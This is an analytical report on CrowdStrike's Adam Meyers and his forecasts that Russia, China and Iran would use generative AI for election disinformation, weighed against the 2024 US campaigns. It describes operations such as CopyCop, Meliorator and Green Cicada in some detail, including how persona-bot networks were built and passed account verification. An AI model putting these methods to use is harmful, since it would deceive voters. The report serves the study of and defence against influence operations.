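# Adam Meyers on Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations that use AI

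## What did Adam Meyers warn of before the 2024 elections?

Adam Meyers heads Counter Adversary Operations, the threat-intelligence arm of the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. In early 2024, with national elections due in dozens of countries, he warned that Russia, China and Iran would mislead voters with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. His warnings concern influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to shape what a population believes or does. CrowdStrike calls them "information operations", or IO. Many of them spread disinformation, which is false or misleading content put out to deceive. (The same content is misinformation when people pass it on without meaning to deceive.) Meyers spoke repeatedly about deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video of a real person appearing to say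 or do something they never did.

Meyers joined CrowdStrike in 2011 to build up its intelligence work and had earlier experience at the US State Department, according to the company's profile of him, *Adam Meyers*. His unit now has more than 500 people, including linguists, reverse engineers and specialists in geopolitics. Its best source of information is Falcon, the security software that CrowdStrike's customers run on their computers. Falcon records what happens on those machines, and the company's staff also investigate break-ins. Meyers's analysts can therefore see the commands hackers type, the files they drop and sometimes the websites they visit during an intrusion. A propaganda campaign on X or TikTok leaves far less evidence on a customer's network. To study one, the analysts have to rely on public posts and other people's reporting, which makes it harder to attribute the campaign,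 that is, to judge with a stated confidence who is behind it.

CrowdStrike also sells protection against the threats that Meyers describes. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told a House subcommittee that September that he leads "the threat intelligence side of our business", and the company says his unit's findings flow directly into Falcon. When CrowdStrike (2024) announced its yearly report on hostile groups in a February press release, it quoted him urging organisations to "embrace a platform-approach", which is what it sells. On its blog, CrowdStrike (2024) presented the report together with three new products from his unit. CrowdStrike's *Cybersecurity and Election Security Resource Center*, a web page for election officials and campaigns, lists media appearances by Meyers and his colleagues above the company's own services. One appearance, by the executive Shawn Henry on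 MSNBC on 31 December 2023, is titled "Generative A.I. is going to change the face of the 2024 election". CrowdStrike may be right about the danger, but it gains when customers take it seriously, so evidence from outside the company deserves extra weight.

### From Taiwan to Britain, January to April 2024

In a statement on deepfakes after Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024, Meyers said he expected criminals and influence operators to use generative AI more over the coming year, as deepfakes became ever easier to make. The Dutch trade site Security Management carried the statement. Meyers's main example was Taiwan, where media had reported that Chinese operators might have made and spread a large amount of AI-manipulated content about President Tsai Ing-wen and the candidate Lai Ching-te. The attribution came from anonymous officials, who pointed to synthetic voices and AI-generated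 avatars, and Meyers presented it as an accusation. He added that pro-Chinese operations had consistently used generative language models through 2022 and 2023.

His other two examples reveal little about foreign states, and Meyers named no state sponsor for either. In the first, voters received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January. Nextgov, in *Russian information operations to likely increase in 2024 amid global election activity* (2024), described the operation behind the calls as linked to Texas. The second was a faked recording of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, discussing how to rig an election by buying votes. The published statement mistakenly dates the recording to "this week". According to *Who can you trust*, an article on deepfakes by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it circulated two days before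 Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. Meyers used the two fakes to argue that generative AI would probably play a considerable part in deceptive content around the 2024 elections, and they are fair evidence for that broader claim.

The best-known version of the warning came on 21 February, the day CrowdStrike released its report. Bergengruen (2024), in *Hackers Could Use ChatGPT to Target 2024 Elections*, an article for TIME, quoted Meyers as saying that the use of generative AI against elections could be a "huge factor". He said that "it's really going to democratize the ability to do high-quality disinformation campaigns" if state-linked groups kept getting better at using AI. He also expected AI to speed up their cyberattacks. He said the problem would "get worse throughout the course of the year".

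Meyers repeated the warning in two CNBC articles. *Deepfakes in an election year*, published in March, dealt with how ready Asian countries were for misinformation campaigns. *State-backed cyberattacks, AI deepfakes, and more*, published in April, covered threats to a general election that Britain expected later in the year. In these interviews, Meyers worried less about the tools than about how receptive the audience would be. Hostile states could use AI to build a story that people would want to accept, and it would be hard to talk them out of it.

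### What CrowdStrike forecast for each state

CrowdStrike's written forecasts are more specific than the interviews, but they are not Meyers's own words. They appear in the *2024 Global Threat Report*, the company's annual public report on hostile groups, which it publishes each February. According to the report, 55 countries that together have more than 42% of the world's population would hold elections in 2024.

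CrowdStrike sorted attacks on elections by how directly they affect the vote. Intrusions into the machines that record and count votes are the most direct and the rarest. Attacks on voter-registration systems and official websites are less direct, as are hack-and-leak operations, in which attackers steal private documents from a party or candidate and pass them to the press or the public to do damage. Feeding false content to voters is the least direct method, and the company judged it "almost certainly the most common" and typically the hardest to prevent.

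CrowdStrike forecast that Russia and Iran would "likely" run information operations against the United States and the European Union, which it said they regard as major geopolitical opponents. In Russia's neighbourhood, it expected the same behaviour "almost certainly" in the elections of Belarus, Lithuania, Finland and Georgia. Its sentence on China named elections in what it called Beijing's perceived regional sphere of influence, such as those in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia, but did not mention the United States. CrowdStrike's press release distinguished less between the three countries, describing all of them as "highly likely" to conduct such operations amid global elections. Landi (2024) reported both versions in *Generative AI and elections are key focus for hackers in 2024*, an article for The Independent.

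CrowdStrike rated it "highly likely" that hostile groups would use AI in information operations against elections in 2024, and it expected domestic partisans to do the same. The forecast was modest, since the company could already point to Chinese AI-generated content critical of Taiwanese candidates. CrowdStrike did not predict in its election outlook that AI would change a result, and came closest when it said 2024 would be "a challenging global test for democracies".

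News coverage sometimes made the forecast sound bolder than it was. Nextgov led with the expectation that Russian operations would increase, while CrowdStrike's election outlook was that the existing pattern of state information operations and short-lived hacktivism was "highly likely to continue".

### The argument, and a proposed remedy

Together, the interviews and the report contain an argument in three steps. The first is that AI reduces the time and labor needed to produce content. A language model writes fluent, varied text in seconds, and image and voice models do much the same for pictures and speech. Foreign operators also no longer need staff who write the target's language well. Mieke Eoyang, then the US deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, made this point about language at a reporters' roundtable that George Washington University hosted. Few people in the field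 dispute this first step.

By "democratize", Meyers meant that more groups can run a convincing campaign if good material no longer requires a large, skilled staff. This reasoning fits small states, hacktivists and domestic partisans better than Russia and China, which already had the people and the money. AI helps those two countries produce more material, faster and in better English, but improving an existing capability is a smaller change than "democratize" suggests.

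The last step concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to accept and hold on to whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Meyers said in the CNBC interviews that people may hold on to a story even when they suspect it is false, if it carries the message they want to hear. CrowdStrike's report similarly said that political polarisation would probably make citizens more susceptible to influence operations, especially those that reinforce a bad opinion of their opponents. It cited a study in the American Political Science Review of why people share political fake news on Twitter, whose main finding, stated in its title, is that partisan polarisation is the primary psychological motive.

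Meyers did not address the problem that a fake can change few votes if it works mainly on people who already agree with it. It may still make them angrier, more likely to vote, or readier to believe that an election was stolen, and those are real harms. But a warning about swayed elections needs some reason to think that false stories also persuade other people, and confirmation bias only explains why the stories last among those who already believe them.

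As a remedy, Meyers proposed a bipartisan non-profit body whose technical staff would examine suspected deepfakes. Members of the public could send in material they doubted and get a verdict from someone with no stake in the race. He admitted that the body would not be foolproof, but thought it would at least give people somewhere to turn.

A correct verdict helps little if it arrives after the vote or if the press cannot report it. The targets of the Slovak recording denounced it at once, and an independent check later found that it was AI-made, but according to Taylor Wessing it had appeared just before a state-imposed 48-hour news moratorium. A body of this kind would also have nothing to examine in a campaign of ordinary-looking text posts that mislead readers about who wrote them. Confirmation bias is another problem, because the people most attached to a fake are the least likely to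 submit it or to accept the answer. Bipartisan control addresses part of this problem, since a verdict from one's own side is harder to dismiss.

### Evidence about code, and the problem of distribution

Meyers told TIME in February 2024 that things would get worse. The AI use that CrowdStrike's analysts had detected by then was in computer code. They had recognised it by the comments in attackers' scripts, since language models tend to annotate their code line by line, which hackers in a hurry seldom do.

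The two cases of AI use that CrowdStrike's report describes in detail involved criminal groups rather than states, and neither involved propaganda. In the second half of 2023, a group that the company calls SCATTERED SPIDER broke into a North American financial firm and ran a script to download identifiers for all its user accounts. The script repeated a pattern of one comment, one command and a new line, which matched the output of Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. CrowdStrike concluded that the group had "likely" used a language model. In the other case, logs showed that a group called INDRIK SPIDER had visited ChatGPT while working its way through a victim's cloud account, presumably to learn how the system worked. CrowdStrike gives criminal groups names ending in SPIDER, and Russian, Chinese and Iranian state groups names ending in BEAR, PANDA and KITTEN.

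The other AI evidence in the TIME article also concerned hacking. Microsoft and OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers using language models to research satellite communications, translate technical papers and get help with coding. Microsoft had not yet found any "significant attacks" that used the models. This evidence shows that hostile groups were trying out AI. A group that uses it to write code may well use it to write propaganda too, but that is an inference, and Meyers's quoted remarks don't distinguish between the two uses.

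CrowdStrike had some evidence about AI propaganda, nearly all of it concerning China. In September 2023 a Chinese campaign that the company judged "likely reliant" on AI-generated images drew engagement from real users on several large platforms. The Taiwanese case followed in January. The company had also seen hacktivists try to build an AI tool for spamming pro-Azerbaijani messages. For Russia and Iran, it cited only "alleged research interest" in deepfakes when discussing AI and elections. In October 2020, without the AI tools now in question, Iran had sent threatening emails to American voters in the name of a far-right group and spread a video that falsely claimed to show people abroad fabricating ballots. The forecast for Russia and Iran thus rested on their past conduct and the technology now being available to anyone. This made it reasonable to predict that they would use AI, but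 gave little indication of how much it would help them.

CrowdStrike conceded that its view of AI use was "likely incomplete". It might have seen too few cases, the AI material might carry no recognisable marks, or attackers might be hiding the evidence. The company's own observations could therefore hardly have proved the forecast wrong.

In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in 2023 that "the hard part is distribution". A propagandist needs places to publish, such as fake accounts or a fake news site (one that poses as an independent outlet but is run by or for a concealed sponsor), and others to push the material to where it can spread. Platforms had become better at disrupting this distribution. Schneier's example was a Chinese campaign from which Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages. He also listed national elections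 in Thailand, Turkey, Spain and Greece that had taken place in the generative-AI era without significant disinformation problems. In another interview, for Synack's *Cyberthreats, AI-enabled disinformation loom over 2024 elections*, he was sure that ChatGPT would be a factor in 2024 and called how big a factor "an interesting question".

The objection challenges a central part of Meyers's argument. Cheap content lets more groups produce a campaign, but it democratises little if nobody sees the result.

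Schneier himself gave some of the best replies. He expected AI to make propaganda cheaper to distribute as well as to produce, and described how this might work with what the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls persona bots. An AI runs a social media account that posts about an invented daily life, joins interest groups, comments on other people's posts and occasionally says something political. One such account has negligible influence, but an operator could run thousands, and their ordinary chatter makes them hard for a platform to spot. CrowdStrike added in its report that large social media companies had cut the staff who enforce their content rules. Landi noted that Elon Musk had dismissed most of the workforce at X, including many moderators.

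Later events partly supported these replies. CrowdStrike has since described Green Cicada, a network of more than 5,000 fake accounts on X that a Chinese-language model probably helped to run in 2024. By late 2026, falsehoods could also reach people without an account that had followers. Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a US Senate candidate. Officials and others also told DiMolfetta (2026), for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that AI makes deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread.

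Still, 5,000 accounts may have thousands of readers or none. Reach is the number of people who saw the content, and effect is whether it changed what they believed or did. Schneier's objection is about reach, so lowering the cost of accounts addresses it only if real people see them. Meyers came closest to predicting an effect in early 2024 with the phrase "huge factor", but he gave no measure for it.

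## What did Russia, China and Iran do with AI during the 2024 US campaign?

Russia, China and Iran ran influence operations aimed at the 2024 US election, and operators linked to each country used, or probably used, generative AI for part of the work. Most of the AI work was routine, such as rewording news articles, writing social media posts and producing profile pictures. Russia's staged videos reached far more people than its deepfake of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Iran's most serious operation, the theft of documents from Donald Trump's campaign, did not depend on AI.

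In October 2024, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a Washington think tank, described Russia as promoting Trump and heavily criticising Harris. Iran criticised both candidates but generally favoured Harris. China attacked both, often with antisemitic tropes.

Much of the public evidence comes from Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, which published five reports on the campaign. Microsoft sells generative AI, so it has some reason to describe misuse of the technology as minor, just as CrowdStrike benefits when people are alarmed by it. But US officials confirmed some of Microsoft's main findings.

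### Russia

CopyCop, a network of fake American, British and French news sites, used AI to write much of its content. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future noticed the network in early March 2024. The company's report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) says the operators took articles from mainstream outlets and had a language model translate and rewrite them, with prompts that set the audience and the political slant. The network produced more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

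Recorded Future thought the network "likely" operated from Russia and was "likely" aligned with the Russian government. Computing's *Russian network found using genAI to spread disinformation* reported that the infrastructure had links to DCWeekly, a disinformation site managed by John Mark Dougan, who has been a fugitive in Russia since 2016.

CopyCop's operators registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May, just after Recorded Future published its findings about the network on 9 May. The new sites focused on the US election and had AI-generated branding and profiles of fictitious journalists, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The network also used deepfakes and AI-generated audio against political leaders in Ukraine and the EU. But Recorded Future saw only limited amplification of CopyCop's AI-generated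 articles on social media, the distribution problem Schneier had described a year earlier.

Doppelganger, another Russian operation, copied the look of real news outlets on sites with addresses such as washingtonpost.pm and fox-news.in. The operators used fake profiles of American citizens to direct readers to the sites, and bought social media advertisements for particular articles. None of this requires AI. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized more than 30 such domains. *Just So You Know* (2024), an announcement by the FBI and CISA, the federal agency that helps to protect election infrastructure, attributed them to actors controlled by the Russian government. Microsoft, which calls the group Ruza Flood, says that Russia's Presidential Administration backs it. The announcement also describes an even simpler method, in which employees of a Russian state media outlet secretly funded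 an American company that spent nearly $10 million spreading pro-Russian stories to a US audience.

Among the AI cases, attribution is firmest for a network of invented people on X. In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts and seized two web domains. According to its affidavits, the software behind the network originated with a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. RT's managers wanted to spread material beyond television. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the network.

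The FBI and its Canadian and Dutch partners described the software, Meliorator, in *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). An operator chose a type of person from a control panel, and the software filled in a location, political views and a biography, then registered an account on X. Its developers called these identities "souls". The operator could then give them "thoughts", which were automated actions such as posting, liking and sharing. X emailed the verification code for each new account to the operators' own mail server, where the software read the code and sent it back.

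The accounts that wrote most of the posts had full profiles with AI-generated photos. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The accounts that looked most real had, in the agencies' words, "no AI-ties". The software built them from data gathered by a web crawler or taken from other sources, and they attracted followers while repeating other accounts' disinformation.

The Justice Department called the network "AI-enhanced", which is accurate but easy to read too much into, because much of the system was ordinary automation. The network is also weak evidence of an attack on the 2024 vote in particular. The sample posts that the department released date from October and November 2023 and mostly defend Russia's position on Ukraine, often with videos of Vladimir Putin. In one, a supposed constituent replies to a candidate for federal office. The network also targeted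 Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and Israel.

CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for information and computer network operations* later cited an unnamed Russian campaign from 2024 that used generative AI to tailor disinformation for audiences in the United States, Israel and Europe. Meliorator and CopyCop both fit that description.

#### Staged videos and a deepfake

Researchers often treat CopyCop and what Microsoft calls Storm-1516 as the same operation. Recorded Future concentrated on the websites and their AI-written text, and Microsoft on the videos, many of which used actors. In one, supposed Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Trump. In another, a fake whistleblower claimed that the CIA had told a troll farm in Kyiv to meddle in the election. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) rated Storm-1516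 the most effective of the Russian groups that Microsoft had followed up to late June.

A typical video first appeared on an obscure account. In September, a YouTube channel that had never uploaded anything else posted a video of a man posing as a park ranger, who claimed that Harris had killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Websites tied to the group repeated the story, and an RT correspondent then linked to one of them. Microsoft found the video unconvincing, like most of the group's work. The group was better at surrounding a claim with apparent evidence and getting state media staff to pass it on.

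Two other videos from the same month allow a rough comparison. Storm-1516 staged one that accused Harris of a hit-and-run, and it received millions of impressions across social media. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, confirmed that it was Russian. Russian-language accounts first posted the other, a deepfake that used an AI-generated voice to make Harris appear to say that Trump refused to "even die with dignity". It got tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent shared it.

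From such cases, Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024) concluded that cruder techniques had far more reach and impact than AI content. The difference in reach is large, though two videos are a small sample and an impression is not the same as a view.

In a video that appeared on X on 16 October, a man accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault. It drew nearly 5 million views in less than 24 hours. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516 with only moderate confidence. The video showed signs of manipulation, but researchers were unsure what kind or how much. If AI had altered the man's face or voice, one of the most widely seen Russian fakes of the campaign would be a deepfake, which would weaken Microsoft's conclusion.

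US officials later described a more deliberate Russian investment in AI. On 31 December 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* linked the centre to Russian military intelligence. The Treasury accused it of directing and subsidising the creation of deepfakes, as The Times of Israel reported, and of manipulating a video to support baseless accusations.

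Other Russian groups used AI for some content and ordinary editing for the rest. Accounts linked to Rybar, a collective of Russian military bloggers, posted a 30-second AI-generated video of zombie immigrants gathering at the southern US border. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-1679 had repeatedly used generative AI against the Paris Olympics, to little effect. For the election, it imitated videos from Fox News, Wired and the FBI. By late October, officials were responding quickly. A speaker at an event held by FDD (2024) described a video that the US government had attributed to Russia within a day.

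### China

Green Cicada, the Chinese-linked operation that relied most on AI, may have been an experiment. Analysts at the Australian security firm CyberCX found the network in May 2024, when they noticed a group of malfunctioning X accounts all posting the same AI-generated response. They traced at least 5,000 accounts to the network, which CrowdStrike later described as well. The system reworded real users' divisive posts as new posts and replies, and boosted others by engaging with them. Its material on Harris included both criticism and support, according to a CyberCX press release (2024). It also covered Australian politics and the riots in Britain.

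In *Green Cicada Network*, published on 13 August 2024, CyberCX was "almost certain" that a system based on a language model controlled the accounts as a group, and thought the network was "likely" still in development. Activity had risen sharply in July, but most accounts were dormant, and CyberCX thought the network was unlikely to be effective in its current state. It was plausible, in CyberCX's view, that the operators were preparing for the US election.

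Strong evidence connects the network to China, but the evidence connecting it to the Chinese state is weaker. CyberCX cited the likely use of a Chinese-language model and links to a researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a large Chinese AI company. It named no government agency as the sponsor and thought one person might have developed the system and run it on high-end consumer hardware. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) later judged it "very likely" that a revived version of the network originated in China.

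CrowdStrike credited the discovery to "industry sources", so Meyers's analysts did not make it. CrowdStrike's short summary said the accounts amplified divisive content to influence public opinion during the election, but left out that most of them were dormant. This makes the network sound more active than it did in CyberCX's account.

Spamouflage, an older Chinese network, has a firmer link to the state and much less visible AI use. Microsoft calls it Taizi Flood and connects it to China's Ministry of Public Security. In April and May 2024, it used hundreds of accounts to stir up anger over pro-Palestinian protests at American universities. Some posed as students and copied directions to the protests from real accounts. Others posted left-wing messages in right-wing groups, perhaps to provoke people or because the operators had misjudged the audience. In September, Axios' *Chinese-linked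 online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024) covered new research on a Chinese influence operation whose accounts posed as American citizens.

Spamouflage then targeted members of Congress who had criticised China. About two dozen accounts accused Senator Marco Rubio of corruption. Others used antisemitic language against Representative Barry Moore, or attacked Senator Marsha Blackburn and promoted her Democratic opponent. The accounts attacking Blackburn tagged celebrities and news outlets but got almost no response from real users. Microsoft wrote in August that a Chinese group had used generative AI with little or no impact, but the company's descriptions of Spamouflage are about copied text and coordinated posting.

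Storm-1852, another group that Microsoft links to the Chinese Communist Party, did better with short videos mocking President Biden, some of which drew hundreds of thousands of views. The most popular post from a separate set of fake Chinese accounts on X had over 44,000 views, and most of their posts had far fewer, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024).

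S&P Global (2024) reported that by September, Google's parent company had removed 22,000 YouTube channels that year for links to Chinese influence operations, twice as many as for links to Russian ones. These totals don't measure how many people watched the channels.

### Iran

Iran had fewer AI-assisted news sites than CopyCop, and they published more slowly. Microsoft used the name Storm-2035 for a network of four sites that posed as American outlets. One site, Nio Thinker, wrote for liberals and called Trump an "opioid-pilled elephant in the MAGA china shop". Another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in Savannah, Georgia. The network was part of a larger campaign that dates back to at least 2020 and also publishes in French, Spanish and Arabic.

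Microsoft found signs in the articles and in the sites' source code that the operators had used AI to rephrase stories stolen from American publications. They also appeared to have used it to write headlines and choose keywords that would attract search engines. In October each outlet was publishing about eight articles a week, or roughly 140 a month across four sites, compared with CopyCop's 19,000. As of August, Microsoft had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media.

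The FBI and CISA listed all four sites among those that the US government attributed to Iran or judged highly likely to be Iranian. They were more cautious about the technology, saying that Iran was "probably" using generative AI. OpenAI's action in August against accounts linked to Storm-2035 supports Microsoft's view that the operators were using such tools.

#### The theft from the Trump campaign

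The hack-and-leak operation against Trump began with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get someone to open a harmful link or give up a password. The hackers worked for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. They targeted about a dozen people in May and June 2024, according to Axios' *Trump, Biden, Harris targeted in Iran phishing campaign, Google finds* (2024), and went after both parties' campaigns.

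In June the group broke into the email account of a former senior adviser and used it to write to a high-ranking campaign official. The message looked like a forwarded email, and its link went through a domain the hackers controlled before taking the reader to the expected page. Roger Stone, a longtime Trump ally, later said that hackers had used his personal account to send malicious links to Trump campaign officials.

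On 22 July someone calling himself "Robert" began emailing campaign documents to Politico, including a dossier on JD Vance, Trump's running mate. The hackers also sent stolen material to people then associated with Biden's campaign. When Politico reported on 10 August that it had received the documents, the Trump campaign confirmed the breach and blamed Iran. Fortune (2024) noted that the campaign cited Microsoft's account of the June phishing but gave no specific evidence of its own.

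Axios' *Codebook* noted in August that none of the outlets known to have received the papers had published them. On 19 August the FBI, CISA and ODNI attributed the operation to Iran and said they were "confident" that Iranians had sought access to people close to both campaigns, according to TechTarget's *U.S. agencies attribute Trump campaign hack to Iran*. The Justice Department unsealed charges against three IRGC employees on 27 September. About four weeks later, a Democratic political operative published the stolen emails, according to Axios' *Codebook* (2024), which credited the news to Reuters.

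The operation did not rely on AI, as S&P Global stated at the time. The hackers needed a trusted person's email account and a recipient who would click on a link, and the papers drew interest because they were genuine. For three months the hackers did not get the exposure they wanted because the editors refused to print the papers, but then an American published them.

### Comparison with the forecast

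Meyers's public appearances during these months mostly concerned other threats. In a September interview at CrowdStrike's annual conference, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Identity-based attacks fuel rise in cyber threats across public and private sectors* (2024), he talked about identity theft and North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false names. He co-hosts CrowdStrike's *Adversary Universe Podcast*, and its episode descriptions from June to 7 November mention no operation against the US election. The closest is an October episode about China's claim that Taiwan was behind a group of hacktivists. CrowdStrike's list of election interviews includes none with Meyers after April 2024. The comparison therefore has to use what he and CrowdStrike said early in the year.

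CrowdStrike was right to expect that hostile groups would use AI and that Russia and Iran would run operations against the United States. Its report had not forecast Chinese operations against the country, so Spamouflage's attacks on candidates for Congress fit the company's vaguer press release better.

Meyers's prediction that AI would "democratize" high-quality disinformation was less accurate. CopyCop used AI to reword news in large quantities, and Storm-2035 used it to disguise plagiarism. The FBI and CISA came closer to Meyers's view in October, when they wrote that generative AI had lowered the barrier to more sophisticated campaigns and was helping foreign groups make more compelling content, faster and on a larger scale. But Microsoft had reported in August that nearly all the groups it followed had tried AI and that many had since gone back to simple edits and false captions. Green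 Cicada is the best example of what Meyers meant, since one person might have been able to run its thousands of accounts, but most were inactive when CyberCX found them.

The known cases may also make AI operations look clumsier than they are. CyberCX found Green Cicada because its accounts malfunctioned publicly, and warned that anyone outside X would find it extremely difficult to detect a more mature version.

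## Did the campaigns have the effect that was feared, and what did Meyers say afterwards?

No public evidence shows that AI-made propaganda from Russia, China or Iran changed the result of the 2024 US election. Meyers did not say whether it had in his written testimony to Congress in the three months after the election, or in his post and press statement on the 2025 report from his company, CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike described hostile use of AI as mostly experimental, but its publicity made that use sound more advanced.

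"Impact" here can mean that an operator used AI, that people saw what it produced, that some of them changed their minds, or that a few then voted differently. AI use is the easiest to establish, because operators leave traces in their text and code, and AI companies can inspect their customers' accounts. Reach is harder to establish, because platforms publish few of their view counts, and bots and repeat viewers inflate them.

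Researchers can measure changes in belief with surveys, or with experiments that show a message to some people and withhold it from others. Experiments measure how a message affects people who are made to look at it, but not how many voters would have come across it. Effects on votes are the hardest to measure because the ballot is secret, nobody can rerun the election without the propaganda, and a shift of a tenth of a percentage point is far too small for opinion polls to detect.

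Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023) tried to trace most of this chain for the 2016 election in a paper in Nature Communications. They matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts by Russian fake accounts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study covers one platform before generative AI, and leaves out Russia's 2016 hack-and-leak operation. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so repeating the study for the 2024 election would be much harder.

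### What Meyers talked about after the vote

In *Big Hacks & Big Tech*, his written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 19 November, Meyers (2024) named three malicious uses of AI: finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and breaking into networks on a large scale. Unsurprisingly, he left out propaganda, as the hearing was about Chinese hacking. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Hearing on Cybersecurity Threats*, the senators asked him about matters such as spyware, routers and the Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. He called the wiretapping systems inside those companies "a goldmine" for a foreign spy.

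In *Unconstrained Actors*, his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security on 22 January 2025, Meyers (2025) wrote that groups linked to Iran had conducted information operations, "including targeting elections". He did not say which elections, or whether the groups had used AI. The Iranian use of AI he described was research into software vulnerabilities. His paragraph on Russia was about intelligence gathering for the war in Ukraine, and his much longer section on China was about espionage and possible sabotage.

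His other appearances had a similar emphasis. CrowdStrike said the podcast's review of 2024, released on 19 December, covered crime in Latin America, Chinese hacking of telecoms companies and police action against criminal groups. In March 2025, Cyber Magazine's *The Cyber Interview* (2025) introduced Meyers by describing stolen identities and North Koreans who take IT jobs at Western companies. But he returned to AI disinformation that September, in an interview with SiliconANGLE (2025).

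These choices reflect his job more than the election. CrowdStrike's customers pay it to keep intruders out of their networks, and in late 2024 the Chinese phone intrusions were the biggest story in that field. But Meyers had called AI a potential "huge factor" in elections, so a public assessment from him would have been useful.

### CrowdStrike's assessment

CrowdStrike published its *2025 Global Threat Report* on 27 February 2025. In the foreword, its chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that malicious use of AI was growing but "remains largely iterative and evolutionary", and that it had only occasionally produced something entirely new. On a web page about the report, CrowdStrike changed the phrase to "largely iterative and experimental". Both phrases mean that hostile groups were mostly using AI to make small improvements to what they already did.

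Kurtz was less restrained on the next page, where he wrote that AI had "played a pivotal role in sophisticated cyberattack campaigns" in 2024 and had helped groups affiliated with China, Russia and Iran run influence operations "to disrupt elections". The last phrase describes the operators' aim, but a hurried reader could easily think they had succeeded.

In the press release, CrowdStrike (2025) quoted Meyers as saying that Chinese espionage and "the rapid weaponization of AI-powered deception" were forcing organisations to rethink their security. This is compatible with the "experimental" verdict if "rapid" refers to the speed of change, since a technique can spread quickly while most of its users are still learning. But "weaponization" suggests a finished weapon, and Kurtz had described something closer to a trial.

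The two statements also differ in scope. Kurtz was summing up all malicious use of AI, including propaganda, while Meyers was addressing companies that buy security software. Meyers immediately went on to discuss stolen identities, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and the need for a "unified platform". None of the eight report highlights listed in the release mentions elections.

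#### The evidence on fraud

CrowdStrike said in the release that voice phishing, or "vishing", rose 442% between the first and second halves of 2024. In vishing, a criminal phones an employee and talks them into handing over a password or control of a computer. CrowdStrike said AI-driven phishing and impersonation had "fueled" the increase.

The report itself gives little support for that. Its monthly counts total 49 vishing intrusions in the first half of the year and 266 in the second, so the percentage starts from a small base. CrowdStrike's account of the calls describes criminals who posed as IT staff, often after flooding the victim's inbox with spam to create a problem they could offer to fix. It does not mention AI. Criminals were also posting forum advertisements to recruit English-speaking callers, which suggests that people were still making the calls.

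The report's good examples of AI-powered deception involve fraud. In one case, reported in February 2024, criminals used deepfakes of a company's chief financial officer and other staff to obtain a transfer of $25.6 million. In another, North Korean operatives used AI to write fake LinkedIn profiles and probably to answer questions in job interviews.

CrowdStrike also cited a 2024 experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked a link in phishing emails written by a language model, compared with 12% for emails that were probably written by people. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage because the 12% came from generic phishing emails. The researchers also tested emails written by human experts, and these had the same click rate as the AI's.

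Even so, the cases show why fraud is easier to assess than propaganda. Successful fraud leaves a record, such as a payment, a click or an employment contract, but there is no such record when propaganda makes a voter slightly more cynical.

#### The evidence on elections

The report has three paragraphs on information operations. One describes Green Cicada, the network of mostly dormant X accounts. According to another, a propagandist "likely" used language models and automation tools in a large campaign aimed at Americans, and several Russian campaigns used AI for text and images. None gives an Iranian example, although Kurtz named Iran in the foreword. The only measure of size they give is Green Cicada's 5,000 accounts. They include no figures for views or engagement and no evidence about what anyone believed.

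CrowdStrike wrote that most consumers do not check AI-generated propaganda for accuracy, and that operators "may achieve their goals even if the target knows the content is fabricated". Meyers had said something similar in early 2024 about people holding on to a story they suspect is false. CrowdStrike's claim is plausible, since a crude fake can still insult an opponent or cheer up a supporter. But CrowdStrike cited no evidence for it and did not say how to tell when a fake has failed, which is hard to do if a fake can succeed without deceiving anyone.

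The shorter versions cover elections even less. The AI examples in CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2025) are false job applicants and some malicious advertising. It mentions AI propaganda only in general terms, for example in a line about hostile groups using the technology to "accelerate misinformation operations". The same phrase appears in a post that CrowdStrike (2025) published under Meyers's name, so it is probably the company's standard wording and not a judgement he reached separately.

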